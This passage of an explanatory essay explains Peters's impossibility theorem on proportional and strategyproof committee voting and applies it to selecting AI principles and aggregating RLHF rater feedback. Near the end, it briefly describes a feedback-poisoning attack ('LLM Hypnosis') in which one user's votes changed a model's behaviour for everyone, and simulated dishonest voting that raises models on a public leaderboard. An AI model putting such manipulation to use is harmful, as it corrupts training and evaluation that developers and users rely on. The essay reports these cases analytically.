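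The proof first reduces the number of perspectives from 200 to 21. To run an election with 21 perspectives, it adds 179 that nobody approves and applies the original rule. Weak efficiency keeps the added perspectives off the committee as long as at least 20 of the 21 have some support, which is enough to fill the seats. Peters considers only profiles where this holds. The committee therefore comes from the 21, and the rule for 21 perspectives inherits proportionality and strategyproofness from the original.

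Next, we reduce the number of participants from 1,000 to 20. To run an election with 20 participants, we copy each ballot 50 times and apply the rule for 1,000. One participant is a quota in the small election (20/20 = 1), and that participant's 50 copies are a quota in the large one (1,000/20 = 50), so the resulting rule for 20 participants is also proportional.

Strategyproofness is harder to show, because the large rule only has to withstand one person's false ballot at a time, and one false ballot in the small election becomes 50 in the large one. Suppose a participant in the small election could gain by dropping approvals. In the large election, let that participant's 50 copies change their ballots one after another. At the start, the perspective without a seat is one they truly approve, and at the end it is one they don't. One copy's change must therefore have moved the committee from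 the first case to the second. That copy gained an approved seat and lost none, which contradicts the large rule's strategyproofness.

This argument works only because there is exactly one more perspective than there are seats. In that case, for any two committees, either one contains one more perspective that a given participant approves, or both are equally good for that participant. With 200 perspectives, the elected perspectives that a participant approves might change from a alone to b and c, and later to a and b. Neither change counts as a gain under the weak definition, although the two together do. The proof therefore has to remove the surplus perspectives first.

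The last step reduces the number of seats. We now have a rule for 20 participants, 21 perspectives and 20 seats. We can use it to run an election with one fewer of each by adding a participant who approves only one new perspective, which nobody else approves. By the lemma, this perspective always gets a seat, so the other 19 seats form a committee for the other 19 participants. A false ballot that succeeds in the smaller election would also succeed in the larger one, because the new participant's ballot and the new perspective stay the same throughout. Repeating this step 17 times gives a rule for three participants, four perspectives and three seats, but the table shows that no rule of this size is both proportional and strategyproof.

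The same construction works for any k of at least three and any n that is a multiple of k. Read in reverse, it extends the impossibility from smaller cases to larger ones, so a developer can't avoid it by duplicating every participant, by adding perspectives that nobody wants, or by adding a seat along with a new one-person party to fill it.

### How a computer found the chain

Checking the table takes a few minutes, but finding it is much harder. A participant can mark any of 16 sets of the four perspectives, so three participants have 4,096 possible profiles. A rule picks one of four possible committees for each profile, so there are 4⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible rules, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

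Peters tested them all at once with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, called clauses, and either finds values that satisfy every clause or establishes that there are none. Each pair of a profile P and a committee W gets a variable that is true if the rule selects W at P. Some clauses require the rule to select at least one committee at every profile, and others prevent it from selecting two. Peters enforces minimal proportionality without clauses by leaving out the variables for committees that would violate it.

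The remaining clauses rule out every pair of outcomes that would reward a participant for dropping approvals, with one clause for each pair. For example, the rule can't select both abd at (ab, ac, d) and acd at (ab, c, d), since participant 2 would then gain by dropping a.

If the solver had found suitable values, they would have formed a giant look-up table defining a proportional and strategyproof rule. It found that none exist, which proves the impossibility in the smallest case but doesn't help anyone understand why it holds.

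A solver can output a proof that the clauses conflict. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* notes that another program can check this proof, but that it can be uncomfortably large and gives a reader no insight into why the clauses conflict.

 

Some computer proofs are very large. In *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Peters mention two from other parts of mathematics that take up 13 gigabytes and 200 terabytes.

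Peters instead used a technique from Brandt and Geist's *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*. Once the solver has shown that the clauses conflict, another program looks for a minimal unsatisfiable set, which is a selection of the clauses that still conflict but would stop conflicting if we removed any one of them. Every clause in the set is therefore necessary to that particular proof, and no others are.

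Such sets can be tiny compared with the original list. In the lecture slides *Automated Reasoning 3*, Endriss (2024) gives an example from another voting theorem in which 12,696 clauses shrink to 21. Peters explains that this tends to happen in voting problems because minimal proportionality restricts the outcome at a single profile and strategyproofness connects just two profiles, so a contradiction may need only a few dozen.

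One list of clauses can contain many minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) describes ways to find a convenient one, such as running the search repeatedly with the clauses in random order, or grouping the clauses so that the search tends to find sets that involve few different elections. Settling arbitrary choices in advance also helps. Peters did this by assuming acd at the start, and then simplified the result considerably by hand, in part by using the lemma.

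The resulting proof is unusually short. The chain has 14 distinct profiles and uses strategyproofness once for each of its 14 changes, plus twice inside each of the seven uses of the lemma. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) used the same method on rules that combine several rankings into one. Its readable proof for five options and two voters takes more than 20 pages and uses strategyproofness over 3,000 times. For four options and four voters, the computer's reasoning involved thousands of profiles, and no readable proof was possible. That paper relies on an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm its result. Readers can check Peters's theorem without trusting a solver, because the table and the steps that extend the result to larger elections form a complete proof.

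### The gap in the 2018 version

The theorem Peters presented at a conference in 2018 had no efficiency condition. Boas Kluiving, Adriaan de Vries and Pepijn Vrijbergen of the University of Amsterdam then noticed a gap in the proof step that removes surplus perspectives. Peters (2020) acknowledged the gap in *Erratum to "Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections"*.

The original argument assumed that a rule never seats a perspective that nobody approves, but neither minimal proportionality nor strategyproofness guarantees this. For example, suppose the profile is (ab, c, d) and there is a fifth perspective, e, that nobody approves. Minimal proportionality requires seats for c and d but allows the third seat to go to e. A rule that seats e avoids the choice between a and b, on which the whole chain depends. If we turned it into a rule for four perspectives, its committee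 would include e, which is not one of the four.

Weak efficiency closes the gap by ruling out such committees. Only the step that removes surplus perspectives needs it, so the 2018 version of the theorem still holds when there are exactly k + 1 perspectives. With more perspectives, solver runs indicated that the 2018 version also holds for small elections, but Peters could not extend this to larger ones.

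In 2023, Peters sketched another repair of the proof, which doesn't assume weak efficiency but replaces minimal proportionality with JR, a stronger condition. It lets a rule leave seats empty, and it needs strategyproofness only to forbid gains by participants who had no approved perspective on the committee before misreporting or who have all their approved perspectives on it afterwards.

The correction makes little practical difference for a developer. AV, PAV and Phragmén's rule never select a principle that no participant approved while leaving out one that somebody did, and it would be strange to train a model on such a selection.

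### Only dropped approvals, and only one seat

Every false ballot in the proof leaves out at least one perspective that the participant approves, and none adds a perspective that they don't. In the table, the false ballot always lists one of two approved perspectives. In the lemma, it lists part of a longer set. The conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness therefore remains even if a developer can detect and block every false claim of approval.

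Under some rules, a voter can also benefit by adding approvals. Peters originally wrote that this never happens under PAV, but withdrew the claim in 2024 because it was false. The theorem doesn't depend on that claim.

Each successful false ballot in the proof also gains exactly one seat. With one more perspective than there are seats, two different committees differ by a single swap, so a participant can at most replace one perspective they don't approve with one they do. The same holds in larger elections, because the construction uses only profiles in which at most k + 1 perspectives have any support. So for every rule that meets weak efficiency and minimal proportionality, within the theorem's limits on k, n and m, there is a profile in which a participant can drop approvals, keep every approved seat they had and gain exactly one more. The size of that gain matters if misreporting has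 a downside, although some rules may allow larger gains at other profiles.

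## Where the impossibility stops applying

Peters's theorem applies only when there are at least three seats and the number of participants is a multiple of the number of seats. It also assumes that the rule returns one committee, that a perspective can hold only one seat, and that participants may approve any combination of perspectives. Relaxing these conditions sometimes allows a rule that is both proportional and strategyproof, but a developer would rarely want to use such a rule.

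### One or two seats

With one seat to fill, the quota is all participants. Minimal proportionality then requires only that a perspective wins if every participant approves only that perspective. AV meets this requirement and is strategyproof. A developer who wants a single reward model therefore faces no conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness, but only because one seat can't be divided among groups.

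With two seats and an odd number of participants, AV even meets JR. With 1,001 participants, for example, the quota is 500.5, so a group that reaches it has at least 501 members, which is a majority. If they all approve some perspective, the top perspective, which AV always seats, must also have at least 501 approvals. Any two majorities overlap, so somebody in the group approves the top perspective, which is all JR requires.

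This guarantee is weak. If 501 participants approve a and b and the other 500 approve only c, AV selects ab, and JR does not protect the 500 because they are half a person short of the quota. Duddy (2014) proved a theorem, restated by Peters, about such near-even splits. Its only requirement for these splits is that in at least one of them, the larger side does not get both seats. With three perspectives and two seats, no rule can meet this requirement while also being strategyproof, in a sense close to Peters's, and never seating a perspective while leaving out another that all the same people and some others approve.

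With two seats and an even number of participants, AV can fail even minimal proportionality. If two participants approve ab and two approve only c, all three perspectives tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking selects ab, which leaves c's supporters without a seat. Peters's computer searches indicate that other rules meet the theorem's conditions in small elections with two seats. But the conflict returns for four or more perspectives if we strengthen two of the conditions. First, the rule must resist every kind of false ballot, not just dropped approvals. Second, if half of the participants in a party-list profile cast the same ballot, at least one perspective on it must get a seat, even if the ballot lists several. The proof starts from the ballots ab, ab, cd and cd, where each side is due one seat. Peters omitted the rest of the proof because it has so many cases.

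### When the seats do not divide the participants evenly

Kluiving and colleagues point out that proportionality is least restrictive when the number of participants is one more than a multiple of the number of seats. With four participants and three seats, for example, the quota is 4/3, so only a group of at least two people, half the electorate, is sure of a seat. Using a solver, they found that a suitable rule exists for this case when there are four perspectives to choose from.

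It would be odd to build a selection process on this exception. With 20 seats, going from 1,000 raters to 1,001 only raises the size of a protected group from 50 to 51. The rules that solvers find have no known short description. Peters also suspects that the impossibility holds for all large numbers of participants, though this is unproved.

Peters did prove the impossibility for the slightly stricter Droop quota, which protects any group of more than n/(k + 1) participants, where the usual quota requires n/k. When k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1 and n ≥ k², no weakly efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee c a seat whenever every member of such a group approves only c, regardless of the other ballots.

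The proof discards the surplus participants. Take 1,003 participants and 20 seats, where the Droop quota is 1,003/21, or about 47.8. If a suitable rule existed, we could fix the ballots of three participants to get a rule for the other 1,000. Any false ballot that succeeded under this smaller rule would also succeed in the full election, so the smaller rule is strategyproof. It is also proportional, because its ordinary quota of 50 exceeds the full election's Droop quota of about 47.8. But 1,000 is a multiple of 20, so by the main theorem no such rule exists. Requiring n to be at least k² keeps the surplus small enough that the smaller election's ordinary quota always exceeds the full election's Droop quota.

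PAV already meets the stricter quota, so it is not an unusual requirement. In the swap argument that proves EJR for PAV, removing a member lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1), so giving an approved seat to any larger group that has none could raise the score.

### Declaring a tie

Kluiving and colleagues let a rule return several tied committees. This removes the arbitrary choice at the start of Peters's proof, but proportionality and strategyproofness still conflict. Their theorem covers the same values of k, m and n as Peters's.

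When the outcome is a set of committees, strategyproofness depends on what counts as a gain. The theorem assumes cautious participants, who misreport only if every committee that could result is at least as good for them as every committee that honesty could produce, and at least one of the former is strictly better than one of the latter. A committee is better for a participant if it has more perspectives they approve. The theorem also replaces weak efficiency with Pareto efficiency, under which a committee cannot win if another would give somebody more approved perspectives and nobody fewer.

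The core of the proof needs only three profiles. Let the ballots be cd, acd and bcd, with three seats. Everyone approves c and d, so both must win seats under Pareto efficiency, and the outcome can only be acd, bcd or a tie between them.

Now suppose participant 2 reports only a. One participant makes up a full quota here and nobody else approves a, so a is guaranteed a seat by a version of Peters's lemma that allows ties. Pareto efficiency still requires seats for c and d, so the outcome is acd, which gives participant 2 everything they want. If bcd were among the winners under honest voting, participant 2 would gain by misreporting, even if they were cautious, so bcd cannot be a winner. The same reasoning applies to participant 3, who could report only b, so acd cannot be a winner either, and no possible committee remains.

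This argument relies heavily on Pareto efficiency. Kluiving and colleagues found a rule that avoids the conflict for three participants, four perspectives and three seats if only weak efficiency is required. The rule takes the largest set of participants who together approve no more perspectives than there are people in the set, then declares a tie among all committees that contain every perspective they approve. For the ballots ab, ac and d, that set is just participant 3, so every committee containing d wins, including bcd. A developer would probably struggle to defend bcd, because swapping c for a would give participant 1 a second approved seat without leaving anyone worse off.

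The solver also found rules that meet all the conditions in this smallest case if all participants are optimists, who expect ties to break in their favour, or if all are pessimists. The theorem doesn't cover Phragmén's rule either, because that rule is not Pareto efficient, as Endriss (2020) notes in *Proportionality, Strategyproofness and Efficiency in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. Phragmén's rule can still be manipulated, though. In the earlier example with five participants, both PAV and Phragmén's rule give a single winning committee before and after the false ballot, so allowing ties would not prevent the manipulation there.

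A developer who trains one model on one committee has to break the tie. Breaking it by a fixed order produces a rule that returns a single committee, so Peters's theorem applies again.

### Several seats for one perspective

A reward model could hold three of ten votes on a jury, or a set of principles could guide three of ten equal blocks of training examples. This looks promising, because proportionality and strategyproofness are compatible when a rule can divide influence into shares of any size. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, showed that whole seats are still too coarse. They consider rules that treat participants alike, so that only the ballots matter and not who cast them. Strategyproofness here means that no false ballot can increase the total number of seats held by perspectives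 the participant truly approves. They prove two impossibilities:

- No such rule can guarantee a seat to every perspective that at least n/k participants approve exclusively, if k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1 and n is a multiple of 2k.
- No such rule can guarantee ℓ seats to every perspective that at least ℓ · n/k participants approve exclusively, if k ≥ 3, m ≥ 4 and n is a multiple of 2k.

The impossibility for the weaker guarantee depends on the condition m ≥ k + 1. With five reward models and 20 seats, a rule could ignore the ballots and always give each model four seats. This would satisfy the guarantee, and no voter could gain by misreporting. Requiring seats in proportion to support rules out such a rule, so the other result also covers elections with more seats than perspectives.

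For many familiar rules, including all Thiele rules, adding participants who approve everything never changes the outcome. For these rules, the first impossibility holds whenever n is at least 2k, without the condition on multiples.

Delemazure and colleagues' proof is far less transparent than Peters's. Its starting case has six participants, four perspectives and three seats, and the smallest contradiction they could extract involves 635 profiles. They checked the result with an interactive theorem prover. The result also depends on the strong notion of strategyproofness. Under Peters's weaker notion, a participant gains from misreporting only if the committee keeps every perspective they approve that was already on it. With that notion, the solver found a rule for the starting case, but the researchers could find no readable description of it.

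The impossibility has an easy exception when k is a multiple of n, because each participant can fill k/n of the seats. Five stakeholder organisations could each assign four of 20 training blocks, and none could gain by misreporting, since a false ballot would only misdirect its own blocks. But this method ignores agreement. If every organisation fills its blocks with its own favourite perspective, one that all five approve may get none. The method would also need at least 1,000 seats for 1,000 raters, and with that many, the seats are closer to shares.

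Allowing fractions is not enough by itself. *Maximum Flow is Fair* (2024) lets each perspective hold any fraction of a single seat and still reports a strong impossibility involving strategyproofness.

### Protecting only the participants with no approved seat

A developer might ask only that participants who approve nothing on the committee cannot gain by misreporting. These participants have the least to lose from a false ballot. Delemazure and colleagues proved that the Chamberlin–Courant rule is the only Thiele rule that offers this protection in every election and also gives a seat to any perspective that a quota of participants approve exclusively. The rule selects the committee that gives the most participants at least one approved seat. The protection also holds in ordinary elections, where each perspective can win only one seat.

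Suppose a participant approves nobody on the winning committee W and prefers another committee V that contains a perspective they approve. Their honest ballot already adds 1 to V's score, the most any ballot can add, and 0 to W's, the least, so no false ballot can raise V's score relative to W's.

Under PAV, a ballot can add more than 1 to a score, which makes manipulation possible. Suppose ten participants fill two seats. One approves ab, one approves only c, and the other eight cast the ballots ac, ad, bc and bd, two participants for each. PAV selects ab, which scores 9.5, ahead of cd with 9. This leaves the participant who approves only c unrepresented. If they falsely add d to their ballot, cd also reaches 9.5 and wins if the tie-break favours it. If the tie-break favours ab, the same manipulation works with the two pairs swapped. Under Chamberlin–Courant, ab and cd score 9 each whether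 or not this participant adds d, so the false ballot changes nothing.

Everyone else can still manipulate, and Chamberlin–Courant was the most manipulable rule in Lackner and Skowron's experiments. A participant's ballot stops counting once a perspective they approve wins a seat, so they have good reason to hide their approval of a perspective that would win anyway.

It also means that the rule ignores the size of a group. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* gives an example with ten participants and five seats. Six participants approve the same five perspectives, and the other four spread their approvals over four other perspectives. With ties broken in a fixed order, Chamberlin–Courant gives the six only one seat, although they make up 60% of the electorate and are due three. The rule therefore fails PJR, though it meets JR.

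Whether this matters depends on what the committee does. Lackner and Skowron describe maximum coverage as a sensible goal for a deliberative body, where hearing many opinions is more important than counting how many people hold each one. If the selected principles are a list of concerns for a model to consider, one seat per group may be enough. But if the committee is made up of reward models that vote on each answer, Chamberlin–Courant could let 40% of the participants outvote the other 60%. Delemazure and colleagues leave open whether another kind of rule could protect unrepresented participants and still give large groups their full share.

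### Ballots that follow a pattern

In all of the results so far, participants can approve any combination of perspectives. Economists have often avoided impossibility theorems by assuming that preferences have some structure. The most famous assumption is that options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

The simplest structure for approval ballots is a party-list profile, in which each perspective belongs to one party and each voter approves exactly one party's perspectives. Botan (2021), in *Manipulability of Thiele Methods on Party-List Profiles*, proved that if everyone's true approvals form such a profile, no voter can gain by dropping approvals under any Thiele rule, for most natural ways of comparing tied outcomes. Because a party's perspectives all have the same supporters, a member who drops one of them mainly makes the rule more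 likely to select another in its place.

The result depends on leaving ties unbroken. In Botan's counterexample, two participants approve a, b and c, one approves d, and one approves e. PAV has three seats to fill, and nine committees tie. If a fixed order of committees favours cde, one of the first two participants can drop c and get abd instead, going from one approved candidate on the committee to two. Feedback on AI models is also unlikely to divide into separate parties, since many statements won broad agreement in Anthropic's public-input project.

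A more flexible assumption is that the perspectives lie on a line and each ballot is an interval, an unbroken stretch of that line. The line might run from "always give a direct opinion" to "never give an opinion", with each participant accepting a range of positions. Social choice theorists call a set of such ballots a candidate-interval profile. Peters restricted the computer search to these profiles and found no impossibility, at least for small values of n, m and k.

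The line has to be fixed before anyone votes. Each profile in Peters's proof for three participants fits on some line, so the contradiction would still follow if we could draw a new line for every profile. No single line fits all of the profiles, because together they include the ballots ac, cd and ad. One of the perspectives a, c and d must lie between the other two, and the ballot that approves those two but not the middle one is not an interval.

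Peters's finding doesn't rule out a proportional and strategyproof rule on a fixed line, but it doesn't provide one, and neither PAV nor Phragmén's rule qualifies. The five-participant example in which a false ballot pays off under both rules fits on the line c, a, b, d. Three participants approve the stretch c, a, b, two approve a, b, d, and the false ballot contains only the endpoint d. Botan uses a similar example to show that PAV remains manipulable under even tighter restrictions.

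Later work has made more progress on proportionality than on strategyproofness. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) shows how to find core-stable committees for candidate-interval profiles. In a core-stable committee, no group could fill just the seats its size entitles it to and give every member more approved candidates than the committee does. This is a stronger guarantee than EJR. The method starts with a committee with fractional seats and rounds along the line, so that every interval keeps at least the whole-number part of its total. Since each ballot is an interval, each participant loses less than one seat. *Reconfiguring Proportional Committees* (2025) remarks that interval restrictions often remove impossibilities, but no later paper appears to have found a rule for this setting that is both proportional and strategyproof.

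A rule can be both proportional and strategyproof when the outcome is a single point on a line. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) studies rules that choose one position between 0 and 1 from everyone's reported ideal. One of them, the Uniform Phantom mechanism, adds n − 1 evenly spaced artificial reports and takes the median of all the reports. If 60 of 100 participants want 0 and 40 want 1, the ordinary median is 0, but this mechanism chooses 0.4. Because the result is still a median, exaggerating can only leave it unchanged or push it further from what the participant wants. A developer could use this mechanism to choose a single setting, such as how readily a model gives opinions, but not to choose 20 principles.

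A broad set of feedback perspectives seems unlikely to lie on one line. *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) argues that people tend to approve similar options rather than unrelated ones, which is plausible when the options are positions on one issue. But principles for a chatbot cover privacy, honesty, religion, tone and much else, and someone's view on one of these does little to predict their view on another.

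Even a little consensus can break the pattern. Suppose everyone approves x, and three camps each add one principle of their own, giving the ballots ax, bx and cx. On a line, x has at most two neighbours, so at least one of these ballots has a gap. Two camps with a shared middle would fit the pattern, but only if nobody skipped a statement inside their range. With 275 statements to judge, as in Anthropic's project, most people would probably skip at least one.

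*Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) also predicts that a few candidates will often spoil the structure, and considers deleting them. A developer who did this would be removing principles from the vote because they fit badly with the others, which is a strange reason to exclude them and gives whoever does the deleting considerable power. Asking participants to mark a range on a scale would guarantee interval ballots, but anyone whose real views have a gap would have to misreport them to vote.

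## What raters and stakeholders gain by misreporting

Apart from a few special cases, any proportional rule sometimes rewards participants for leaving a perspective they find acceptable off their ballot. Whether participants do this depends on what they want. Peters's theorem concerns participants who care which perspectives win seats, but many people who rate AI answers do it for money and may never use the finished model.

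### Who cares which perspectives win

A rater paid a fixed fee per task earns the same whichever perspectives win. Working out which false ballot would help their preferred perspectives takes time and earns them nothing extra, so they have more reason to rush than to vote strategically. The theorem still applies to the voting rule, but an extra seat gained by misreporting is worth little to them.

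Pay can encourage a different kind of misreport. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project for training a language model with RLHF, screened applicants for rater jobs partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that agreement below 75% counted against them. Anyone who knew this had a reason to guess what the researchers would say. In an approval vote, the same pressure would lead raters with unusual views to leave those views off their ballots to protect their income, and even a proportional rule can't represent a view whose supporters hide their support. Developers can also design payments that reward honesty.

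Users do care about the outcome, mainly because they want better answers for themselves. A programmer who accepts both "admit uncertainty" and "keep code short" might expect everyone else to approve the first and so mark only the second, which is the free-riding the theorem describes. But the programmer may barely notice which principle wins a seat on religious questions, so the number of winning principles they approve of is only a rough measure of what they get from the vote.

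The theorem's assumption fits advocacy groups and affected communities best. An organisation for disabled people, for example, cares how the model treats everyone, including people who never gave feedback, and its staff may have time to study the voting rule. Elections among such organisations would also tend to be small. Lackner and Skowron found that in elections with 24 ballots, somebody could usually gain from a false ballot under PAV or Phragmén's rule, and 24 organisations casting one ballot each would make an election of that size.

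A developer may not need a proportional rule at all, depending on why it asks for feedback. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. InstructGPT's researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A rater who disagrees has made a mistake, and no group of raters is owed a seat.
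- **Evidence.** Raters help the developer find something out, which may be a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or an attitude, such as what a community finds offensive.
- **Authority.** Raters act as a "mini-legislature", and the developer has reason to follow their decisions because of whom they represent, even if it disagrees.

Proportionality matters most in the third case, which Coyne recommends for political controversies such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Coyne would let the developer decide the model's tone. When raters provide evidence about a community's attitudes, the developer mainly needs a representative sample and honest answers, and a strategic ballot distorts the estimate of those attitudes.

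Coyne argues that raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents. Advocacy groups, which have the most reason to vote strategically, put themselves forward, so on this view they have the weakest claim to a binding vote. Members of a random sample have a better claim, but many of them may not care enough to work out how to vote strategically.

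### How one strategic rater can change a model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care about the outcome. In their model, an answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of the answer's measurable features. Each rater compares pairs of answers, and a dishonest rater chooses as if they had different weights.

One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers, which differ on two features we can call directness and warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on each feature, while answer B scores 3/4 on directness and 0 on warmth. The first rater values only directness and the second only warmth. If both report honestly, A is worth 1/2 to each of them, or 1 in total, and B is worth 3/4 in total, so a developer who maximises the total chooses A.

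Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like directness. Under the reported weights, A is worth 0 to the first rater and 1/2 to the second, while B is still worth 3/4 in total. The developer switches to B, so the first rater gets 3/4 instead of 1/2 and the second gets nothing.

Raters who can only pick one of two answers can still exaggerate by always picking the same kind of answer. The standard statistical model assumes that people with a weak preference sometimes pick the answer they like less, so raters who never do so appear to have a strong preference.

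Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can make Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published training method, almost worthless to everyone. In their example, all raters but one want the same feature, and answer A has plenty of it. The remaining rater wants a second feature, which answer B has only a little of. B also has a lot of a third feature that nobody values. When the remaining rater claims to want the third feature as strongly as the model allows, the method selects B. That rater gains very little, while the others lose nearly all the value they would have gotten from A.

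The example relies on an extreme difference in reported strength. With 101 raters, the liar claims a preference 100 times as strong as anyone else's, which is just enough to match the other 100 combined. A developer could prevent this by scaling each rater's weights to the same overall length, but the lie in the two-rater example would still narrowly work (0.53 for B against 0.50 for A).

More generally, every strategyproof method of this kind achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average value to the raters, where k is the number of raters (elsewhere, k is the number of seats). With 100 raters, such a method can guarantee at most 1% of the best possible average.

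To see why, suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. Everyone's second choice is the same compromise, which they value almost as much as their favourite. The compromise is worth nearly 100 in total and each favourite only about 1. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular rater or only choose between two fixed answers. The first kind of rule selects that rater's favourite, and the second misses the compromise unless it is one of the two answers. Choosing among such rules by lottery doesn't help much.

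AV seems to do better than this result allows. If all 100 raters approve both their favourite and the compromise, AV selects the compromise for a single seat. It can do this because approval ballots treat the two answers as equally good, and AV is no longer strategyproof once preferences have more than two levels. But a single rater who drops the compromise here doesn't change the outcome, because the other 99 still approve it. The 1/k limit is therefore a poor predictor of how well AV would do here.

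### A median instead of a sum

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's weights separately and then training the model on the median weight for each feature. Because the weights are estimates, they use a range of plausible medians and select the behaviour whose worst result across that range is best.

As with the median scores in Conitzer and colleagues' example, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating a weight. This protection depends on strong assumptions. A rater's values must be a weighted sum of known features, their comparisons must cover the whole range of behaviours the model could end up with, and the model must be able to change each feature independently of the others. The last assumption fails in the two-rater example, where the more direct answer was less warm. Principles for a chatbot often conflict in the same way, as brevity and completeness do.

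Under these assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so the method is approximately strategyproof. The upper bound on how far the model falls short of the best possible average has one term that shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows and another proportional to k/√n. If there were ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The real requirement may be lower, since this is an upper bound.

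The method can also fail minorities with strong preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 strongly want it, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so including the feature would raise total value, but the median is −0.1, so the method suppresses it. Recruiting more raters doesn't help if the split stays the same. The claim that the method approaches the best possible average therefore seems to hold only if preferences are spread fairly evenly around their average. On any one feature, the median reflects the majority's preference, as AV does when it fills every seat from the largest group.

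*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), gives a more reassuring result about ordinary RLHF, in which developers pool all the raters' choices. The result also assumes that values are weighted sums of features, and that the model faces the same mix of prompts in use as in training. Each person then benefits as much as if the model copied the choice of a randomly picked rater for every prompt. If honest raters always choose the answer they prefer, a false choice only makes that answer less likely, so nobody gains by lying. When everyone rates an equal share of each kind of prompt, this amounts to a random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows that rater's report.

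The two papers differ partly because raters who always choose their preferred answer can't exaggerate any further. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the trained model's answers, while Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer selects whichever behaviour scores highest. The more strongly training favours high scores, the less Wojtowicz and colleagues' reassuring result applies.

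Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the random dictatorship can also perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case, when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then compared it with the best achievable total on four sets of real choices, including comparisons of language-model answers by 2,387 people. The loss was limited in all four, which is some reason not to treat worst-case bounds as predictions of how the rule will perform in practice.

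### How much strategic feedback has anyone observed?

Most claims that RLHF raters vote strategically rest on theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated raters as possibilities, without estimating how common they are. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that pooling comparisons with a rule like the Borda count can reward misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) assumes in its model that paid workers misreport to gain either money or long-term influence.

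A study of music recommendations provides better evidence. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people used a custom music player. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and gave participants different descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. People who were told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who were told that it mainly used listening time. Those who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't.

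Clicking "like" more often may just help the algorithm learn, so it isn't necessarily dishonest. But nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. This closely resembles dropping an approval. These people were shaping their own recommendations, whereas a rater's answers are mixed with thousands of others to train a model for everyone, so a rater probably gains much less by misreporting. Still, the experiment suggests that people respond to what they hear about a rule, so a developer who explains that PAV discounts a participant's second and third seats may also teach some participants to free-ride.

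The campaign to save GPT-4o shows that users can organise around a model's behaviour. OpenAI removed the older model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from the campaign. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), many supporters relied on the model for their work or felt attached to it as a companion. These users had a strong interest in the outcome and acted together, but the studies describe open protest rather than false feedback.

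OpenAI's response did give users a possible reason to act strategically. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in August 2025 to keep GPT-4o for paying users and to watch its usage when deciding when to retire it. Someone who had come to prefer the new model for most tasks could have kept using the old one to raise its usage and delay its retirement. We can't tell from the size of the protest whether people did this.

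Companies have a financial motive to influence public rankings of AI models. The website LMArena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated dishonest votes using more than 100,000 real ones. Dishonest voters chose the favoured model whenever it appeared, and otherwise chose the worse of the two models to pull down the favoured model's rivals. Many models rose two or three places when fewer than 2% of the votes were dishonest, and some rose 15 places when up to 10% were. The simulations don't measure how often people actually vote dishonestly. The rankings also evaluate finished models, although developers can train on similar comparisons.

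*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that, in some systems, one user's votes on a model's answers can change its behaviour for everyone. This was a deliberate attack, so it is not evidence of how many ordinary users would misreport.

### Answers without a stable preference

Careless or unstable answers are better documented. In a linguistics task in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 paid crowdworkers because of inattention and poor quality. They had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The task did not involve RLHF, but the result is what one would expect when quick, careless work earns the same fee as careful work.

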